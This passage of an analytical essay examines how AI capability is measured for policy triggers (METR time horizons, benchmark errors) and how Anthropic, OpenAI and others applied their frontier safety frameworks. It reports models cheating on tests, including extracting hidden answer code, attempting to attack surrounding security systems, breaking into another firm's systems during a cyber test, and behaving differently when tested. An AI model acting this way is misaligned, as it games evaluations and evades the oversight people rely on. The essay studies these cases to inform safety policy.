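- With no escape clause, the government complies in normal years and repeals the rule in the first bad one.
- If it can skip a year at a price of 20, it pays that price in the bad year and keeps the rule.
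- If skipping costs only 5, it skips every year.

If repeal costs only 8, no price will work, because the government would repeal the rule to avoid any price above 8 and would pay any price below 8 every year.

The American board's law had an escape clause that let Congress replace the board's cuts with other measures that saved as much. This condition was fair but hard to meet, because lawmakers would have had to impose the same losses on somebody else, and repealing the law was easier. The Bank of England's "knockouts" had the opposite fault, because they let the Bank end its guidance on interest rates with no stated penalty. Denmark has no escape clause, but FH's figure of 0.9 per cent of GDP serves a similar purpose, because voters can see from it what a weaker link would cost.

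These few cases come from countries with very different politics, and most had several supports at once, so they cannot prove how much any single support contributed.

### The objection from later majorities

Binding a future government limits what its voters can choose. A Dane who was 18 in 2024 had no vote in 2006, yet may have to work until 74 because of what parliament agreed that year. The earlier majority might also have been wrong, or circumstances might have changed, as they had by the time the US Supreme Court struck down the Voting Rights Act's old formula. Jason Lewis, a Republican congressman, made a version of this argument against the Medicare board. In AAPC's *New budget law kills super MedPAC board*, he objects that Congress needed a supermajority to block the board's proposals and that no court could review its decisions. He didn't mention that Congress could substitute other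 savings, but his complaint was partly justified. Unelected officials would have decided which doctors to pay less, and Congress had tried to make their power hard to remove.

The objection is much weaker when a later majority can repeal the rule in the ordinary way, because current voters still make the final decision. The rule changes only who has to act. Opponents of a tax increase or a higher pension age must pass a law to stop it, whereas without the rule its supporters would have to pass one to enact it.

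This can make a large difference where several bodies have to agree. Suppose a new law needs the approval of two houses and a president, and each has an even chance of approving any change. If their decisions are independent, the promised action would happen in 12.5 per cent of cases if it needed a new law, and in 87.5 per cent if a new law were needed to stop it. In practice, repeal is easier if one party controls all three bodies or the parties generally agree. Requiring a new decision to stop the action makes little difference when a single body makes the rule and can also withdraw it. A company can drop a promise by publishing a new policy, as the AI developer Anthropic did in 2026 with its pledge to pause development.

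Shifting the burden, however, can let a minority in a system with many veto points keep an old rule in force against the wishes of most voters. In June 2021, Swiss voters rejected a new law but were not asked about the existing levy, so the result is not quite an example. Still, some of the 51.6 per cent who voted no must have been surprised to pay more for heating oil six months later. Denmark's procedure meets the objection better, because each parliament votes on the next rise, and the people affected have 15 years' notice and can vote in at least three general elections before it takes effect.

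## Measuring AI capability for use in a trigger

The Danish pension age and the Swiss levy depend on life expectancy and fuel emissions, which statisticians were measuring long before anyone tied a promise to them. No official series exists for the abilities of AI systems. Anyone who wants a promise to depend on those abilities must first build a test, usually called a benchmark. That means choosing four things:

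- a set of tasks
- a way of running the model, including the software (the "harness" or "scaffold") that connects it to its tools and to the task
- a rule for scoring each attempt
- a method of turning all the scores into one number

Each choice can change the measured result. ARC-AGI-3 is a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, in which a model has to solve puzzles in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, gives two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the software harness that the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9 per cent with one that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A commitment triggered at 80 per cent would have taken effect with the second harness but not the first, and its drafters might not have thought to specify which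 to use.

### How METR produces a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. This number is easier to understand than a percentage on a puzzle test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

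METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a trial of the task.
2. It runs the model six times on each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text the model may produce.
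3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

In a post of March 2026, METR (2026) set out the curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

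For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h was just under 12 hours, and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. Its 80 per cent horizon was therefore 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. Horizons have recently doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the 80 per cent horizon would take about 13 months to reach 12 hours, so if a promise specified "a 12-hour horizon" without a success rate, its due date would be uncertain by more than a year.

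A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for 12 hours, or do everything a person does in that time. The people who set METR's times came to each task with little background, like a new freelancer, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. A model's results also vary widely between tasks near its 50 per cent horizon. When GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, thought that many people overstated the precision of the measurements.

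### How analysts' choices move the reading

In its March post, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways. The last column below shows how far each change would move a projected crossing date, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

| Method | 50 per cent horizon | Effect on the crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | |
| Assume perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 h | 1.7 months later |
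| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 2.6 months later |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min | 3.0 months later |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months later |

Oddly, giving the model a better record lowers its horizon in the second row. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50 per cent at a longer task length. A model could therefore improve on easy tasks and move away from the threshold.

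The reading fell on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a few public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. A few tasks can therefore change the reading by 40 per cent even if nobody has done anything wrong. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

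METR also made an ordinary mistake in its calculation, which until 3 March 2026 included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent, enough to turn a 15-hour reading into a 12-hour one. If a commitment had taken effect at a 14-hour horizon, a developer could have begun to carry it out because of a reading that METR then withdrew. Drafters should decide beforehand whether a correction reopens the finding that the threshold was reached.

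*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, tested the assumption that METR knows exactly how long its tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, equivalent to about five months of progress at the recent pace. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so the speed of progress seems to be better known than its present level.

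Drafters could define the threshold relative to an older model, for example as ten times the time horizon of Opus 4.6 on the same tasks. An error that affected both models equally would then cancel out. However, drafters would need to keep the older model available for testing, and the errors may differ if METR hires stronger people for the hardest tasks.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored runs that involved cheating. The last column below adds a projection to a threshold of 160 hours, about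 a month of full-time work, assuming the horizon doubles every four months.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval | Wait until 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 15 months |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 months |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | None |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard practice is to count cheating as failure. That makes sense if the promise concerns useful work, because copying an answer does not show that the model can do the job. But if the promise is meant to guard against a model that evades restrictions, a successful cheat is evidence of the dangerous ability, and scoring it as zero conceals that evidence. Discarding the runs avoids choosing between these scorings, but it left METR with no data on several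 of its most informative long tasks.

METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores shared by OpenAI to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That was probably right, but this method is awkward for a trigger, because an evaluator who uses the trend to interpret a strange reading will be slow to recognise a model that really has jumped ahead of it.

METR was not fully independent either. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

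### Tests that run out or break

Every task set has a limit above which it cannot distinguish between models. METR's current version in early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). No task took longer than 30 hours. METR introduced this larger set in January and, in its progress report for February, already described it as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026), meaning it had little room left to measure stronger models. On 8 May, METR added a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. A trigger at 160 hours would have relied on extending the curve far beyond the longest task.

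*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evaluations that METR released on 20 November. Newsroom America reports that they include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks come closer to the judgement that research requires, but somebody has to grade them, which again raises the problem of who decides.

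Adding longer tasks raises the ceiling, but it also interrupts the series, as Argentina's new base year did for GDP. When METR moved to version 1.1, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, partly because some older models were no longer available to the public. A statistics office can usually recalculate GDP for past years, but an evaluator cannot rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. The evaluator therefore has to run any comparison of the two task sets while the older models are still available.

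A benchmark can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The best score on the hardest tier had been about 5 per cent when that tier opened in July 2025. By September 2026, about three months after the correction, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

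SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix faults in real software. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the set. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16 per cent of the full set, so a model that solved every problem properly might have stalled near 84 per cent and never triggered a commitment set at 90 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores without any gain in ability. These two faults bias the score in opposite directions, and nobody could tell from the score alone how far they cancelled out.

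Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

### Whether the indicator is slow

Finland counts its Swedish speakers every ten years, and the United Nations reviews the least developed countries every three. AI capability changes too quickly for readings that far apart to be useful. The best ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.5 per cent when the test appeared in March 2026, 30 per cent in late July and 62.7 per cent on 3 September. An official who checked the score only once a year, in March, could have gone until the following March without knowing that it had passed a threshold of 5 per cent, or even one of 60 per cent.

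An indicator that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(R/D) between readings R months apart. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 8 between yearly readings and by a factor of 512 between readings three years apart. Testing each new model before release is safer than testing on a fixed schedule. METR needs at least one or two weeks for an evaluation, which is fast enough, but it has no duty to test every model. In mid-2026 its tracker listed GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as models without a time horizon. A trigger therefore needs an evaluator who is obliged to take the readings.

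A persistence requirement for a town's population means counting it again years later, but an evaluator can test the same AI model again immediately, using different tasks. Retesting protects against a lucky result without a delay in which a stronger model might appear.

Time horizons have at least grown regularly enough to project. The February 2026 measurement for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and reaching 160 hours would take a 13.3-fold increase, or about 3.7 doublings.

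| Doubling time | Basis | Wait from February 2026 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January estimate of growth since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | More recent estimates | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | Close to the original paper's seven months | 25 months | March 2028 |

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's interval for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. That is 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of growth at one doubling every four months, which may be longer than a developer has to prepare.

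If safeguards take six months to build and the horizon doubles every four months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in that time, so work must begin when it reaches 57 hours (160/2.8). If the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of 2.3, work must begin at a reading of 25 hours, which was still above the range that METR could measure reliably with version 1.1. If the safeguards take a year, the starting level with the same allowance is about 9 hours, which Opus 4.6 had already passed in February.

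The rate may also change because developers use AI to build better AI. METR spent August to October examining this at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of test results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration but stressed that this was very uncertain. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would become about two, and the 15-month wait would shrink to eight.

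Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, but these were mostly in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because developers can check answers automatically.

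Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth METR measured while models were between 2 and 30 minutes is a poor guide to how fast they will reach 160 hours.

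### Benchmarks and real research

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections of this kind greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Using internal data from Google and OpenAI, he estimates that models complete real research tasks 80 per cent of the time when the tasks are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the recent pace.

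OpenAI's data look more impressive at a lower success rate. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's agents completed research tasks on their own, with tasks grouped by how long a person would need. Applying METR's curve to these results gives rough time horizons, if the two groups are treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
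| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark, while the 80 per cent horizon would take about 19 months to double. Two groups of tasks are thin evidence, and the 80 per cent horizons are well below the task lengths in both. Still, the October figure matches Naam's. Optimists and sceptics may be looking at the same progress, with models starting to finish some long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

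The success rate a trigger should use depends on the danger. An attacker who can try a hundred times may need only an occasional success, so even the 50 per cent horizon could give a late warning. A company can't hand its research over to agents that fail half the time unless people check their work, so a promise about automated research could reasonably use the 80 per cent horizon.

For that second kind of promise, records of real work are better evidence than a benchmark. But the developer keeps those records and controls how staff estimate the human time for each task. A company close to its own capability threshold would then be tempted to misreport, like a Spanish town a few names short of a larger grant. An outside evaluator could check the estimates by redoing them for a random sample of tasks. It would also need the right to publish its findings, which METR did not fully have at Anthropic.

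## What AI developers promised and what they did at the threshold

The companies that keep these records also wrote most of the promises that depend on them. Since 2023, leading AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it must have. Each framework defines levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. A typical threshold is the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

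### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Such a commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not. In his main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious amateur through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y is a set of safeguards strong enough that even a determined user cannot get such advice from the model, and terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

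Like other conditional promises, this one can be acceptable to people with opposite forecasts. Karnofsky thought that those who doubt the danger could expect the promise to require little more than testing.

Testing for X is difficult, though. In the ideal experiment, amateurs would try to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can run that. Developers mostly use easier tests, such as questions about laboratory problems. A model that fails an easy test almost certainly can't do the harder task. Once models begin to pass, the developer loses that evidence of safety but still doesn't know whether they are dangerous. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards required once tests suggest that the capability is near.

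### Three companies' frameworks

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with the 2024 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies, as Karnofsky describes them. It also includes Anthropic's later exit clause.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI Safety Levels, such as the ability to raise the risk of a biological attack substantially | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" |
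| Decider | The company | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The company |
| Consequence | Stronger security and protection against misuse, with a pause if they are not ready | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Safeguards chosen case by case, with a hold if they are not ready |
| Exit clause | Since February 2026, no pause unless Anthropic has a significant lead | Weaker safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | "Additional protocols" instead of a hold |

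All three companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds. At OpenAI, a committee of the board oversees the decision, but the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which company leaders can reject.

To use its exit clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done, judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards in one step, but not over several. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a rival's rate 4, so OpenAI could go down to 5. If the rival has a similar clause and drops to 2 because of a third company, OpenAI could then go down to 3.

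Google DeepMind's 2024 text was less strict. If a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company could hold the model back or adopt extra measures, such as more precise tests.

### Independent scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a non-profit. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for something the framework does not mention, to 100 per cent. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. The overall score weights four areas equally.

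| Score (per cent) | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Safeguards | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Median of the twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

The last row shows that a developer could already score 54 per cent, three times the median, by copying the best existing promise on every point. The gap is widest in governance, where seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

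The absolute scores mean less. The criteria come from a standard that SaferAI's researchers helped write, and scorers might differ by much more than the one point separating Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The study measures only written promises, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. It scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 revision.

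The study also reports that xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft framework. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted them. Whatever xAI's reasons were, nobody could hold the company to those thresholds afterwards.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters against requests for help with weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. It was the first of the three developers to apply a higher level of protection because it could not show that the lower one was enough. Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

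OpenAI took the same approach. It prepared stronger biological safeguards that June as its models approached the High level, and later began planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

These decisions reversed the burden of proof. The rule as Karnofsky stated it requires safeguards when a model has the capability, but in practice they were required when the developer could not show that the model lacked it. This is sensible when a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary precaution. If missing safeguards do 20 times as much harm as needless ones, a developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

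But by the same calculation, 2025 was an easy test. The safeguards did not stop either company from releasing its models, so a false alarm cost little. If a commitment requires a halt to development that costs 20, the developer should act only above a probability of 50 per cent, and it has a commercial reason to find the evidence unconvincing.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic removed the most demanding part of its Responsible Scaling Policy before ever having to carry it out. The earlier policy had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic built the new policy around published safety plans, called Frontier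 Safety Roadmaps, and Risk Reports on its models.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one does not, the careless one will build the dangerous model anyway, and the careful one will have less influence over what happens next. But when two developers have equally good models, which is when competition is strongest, neither has a significant lead. A promise with this condition would then require neither to pause, even if both thought the danger was real. Making the pause depend on what both developers do would avoid this problem, but one company cannot arrange that alone.

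Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down by choice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed a delay to the next model's training in November 2026. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that Amodei described the delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. Anthropic is using the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, and may extend the delay if progress by January is poor. It has also begun waiting 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.

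Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. The post concedes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The delay was therefore probably real, but no published threshold triggered it or will end it.

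### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before. The company was already dealing with a July attack in which other OpenAI models taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

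OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described the slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting for more secure systems. New monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored activity.

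OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) described Astra as the first model at the Critical level and its safeguards as sufficient for release. OpenAI began releasing the model that week but gave only a small group of testers access to its strongest cyber abilities.

| What the 2025 framework provided | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Applied the 2025 version to Astra and promised a later revision |
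| "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls, and continued the rest |
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation, network controls and monitoring in stages |
| Sufficient safeguards before release | Judged them sufficient on the day it named Astra Critical |
| Publish information about major deployments | Announced the possible Critical rating within a day, before release |

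The second row matters most. OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. It can reasonably argue that "cannot rule out" is not a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, and that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI believed it had those safeguards by the time it reached the "cannot rule out" conclusion. On that account, it never accepted at the same time that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were inadequate, so the duty to halt never arose.

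The defence works only because OpenAI controlled the timing of both findings. It had also left the Critical standard blank. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already noted that the responses to Critical thresholds were "not yet specified". OpenAI therefore wrote the standard in the same weeks that it needed to meet it, with a finished model waiting. A Northern Ireland minister would be in the same position if they chose how to treat undecided voters only when the polls were level.

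Astra's safeguards were still substantial. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. But the September post did not state what refusal rate Astra had to achieve, so outsiders cannot tell whether it passed comfortably or narrowly. If each attempt has an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 59 per cent. OpenAI relies on further filters and monitoring to stop the attempts that Astra does not refuse.

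OpenAI was cautious in its finding. The evidence it described included working attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have used that difference to argue that it had not been reached.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new procedures. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The company was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

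### The threshold for AI self-improvement

OpenAI's framework also covers the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The concern is that new abilities would arrive faster than people could test for them. A model reaches Critical in this category if it meets either of two conditions:

- It is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI calls this the leading indicator.
- It produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". This is the lagging indicator.

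OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at the faster pace and so about 20 weeks at the old one. The framework does not define "several months", but at five times the old speed, each month of waiting brings five months of progress at the old pace.

| Length of "several months" | Equivalent progress at the 2024 pace | New generations completed |
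|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 3 |
| 6 months | 30 months | 6 |
| 7 months | 35 months | 7 |

Seven months would therefore bring almost three years of progress at the old pace before the threshold took effect. Even if time horizons had been doubling only every seven months at that pace, as METR first estimated, they would grow 32-fold in that period. The table also assumes that research jumps straight to five times its old speed. If it instead accelerated steadily to that speed over the preceding year, that year would add another three years of progress.

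The wait of several months is a persistence requirement, which keeps one lucky release from triggering a halt. Waiting is risky because the indicator could move very fast.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, makes this objection and two others. It assumes six months and puts the progress at roughly three years, which is slightly high. It points out that Anthropic had used a twofold speed-up as its threshold. That threshold gives a much earlier warning, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 would already be close to it.

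The post also criticises OpenAI for certifying the result itself. The documentation for GPT-5.5 describes outside organisations' tests of the model's biological and cyber abilities, but none of self-improvement.

The post also argues that nobody can measure a fivefold speed-up. One of the better-studied trends is the rate at which developers learn to train models with less computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of how long this efficiency takes to improve by a fixed factor has a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The post suggests that such uncertainty might already hide a fivefold acceleration, which slightly overstates the problem. If the estimates for two periods were each this uncertain, with independent errors, a measured ratio of 5 would be compatible with a true ratio between about 2.2 and 11. An evaluator could be fairly sure that research had accelerated but could not tell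 a threefold speed-up from a fivefold one, and the threshold depends on that distinction.

The post proposes a replacement commitment to halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50 per cent time horizon has reached two months. This is clearer, and OpenAI would not decide whether the threshold had been met. The post expresses hope for roughly two years from May 2026, but the threshold may arrive sooner. Two months of full-time work is about 320 hours. Starting from the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026, and using the post's doubling time of 3.5 months, a model would reach 320 hours in about 17 months, or mid-2027. METR's readings were already unreliable above 16 hours, so the proposal needs tests that can measure much longer tasks.

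Nobody defended OpenAI's threshold in the discussion that followed the post. One commenter wanted development to stop immediately and was told that a future red line is more politically acceptable than one today.

The framework offers some protection against delay. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and says that models it forecasts to reach Critical need extra safeguards during development. A model reaches the lower High level when its help is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable research engineer, but the only specific requirement at that level is better security. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company's position was that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it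 is safe. This position is stronger than the threshold but includes no measurement.

### Whether the promises worked

Critics can read this record as a series of promises that gave developers time and restrained none of them. In this reading, developers gained the trust of governments and the public by promising to stop at a dangerous level, then changed the promise or decided they had satisfied it when that level came near. Anthropic dropped its pledge, and OpenAI released its first Critical model within days of giving it that rating. Even the longest delays had little to do with thresholds. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's November delay was voluntary.

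The argument for the frameworks is that without them there would have been fewer safeguards, fewer tests and much less disclosure. OpenAI's staff had a written definition of Critical to compare Astra with, and the company announced an unwelcome result within a day. It then restricted some of the work on a valuable product before any outsider could have known of the danger. Anthropic's promise also gave its security and safety teams a deadline, and Karnofsky reported in 2024 that the company was hiring heavily for those teams so that they would be ready for its next threshold.

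It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the frameworks. A company whose models have just broken into another firm's systems will tighten its security whatever its framework contains. The clearest evidence of the frameworks' effect is probably from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse without a public incident to force them. Those companies also had the two highest scores in the SaferAI study. xAI, which scored 16 per cent, released Grok 4 without the usual report on its test results, although its framework had promised to share them. This is only a correlation, and companies that care more about safety would probably write better frameworks and also behave better without them.

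The two accounts are compatible because they concern different consequences. The promises worked reasonably well when they required a developer to add something to a product it could still sell, but there is little sign that they can make a developer give up a product or a competitive lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts Amodei's claim that rivals copy good practices when job candidates start asking for them, but thinks the best practice available is still "woefully inadequate". Amodei himself now considers voluntary commitments insufficient.

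In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI says that its pause in training and evaluation that September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other developers were working to comparable standards. It proposes shared capability thresholds that no developer could pass without showing that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

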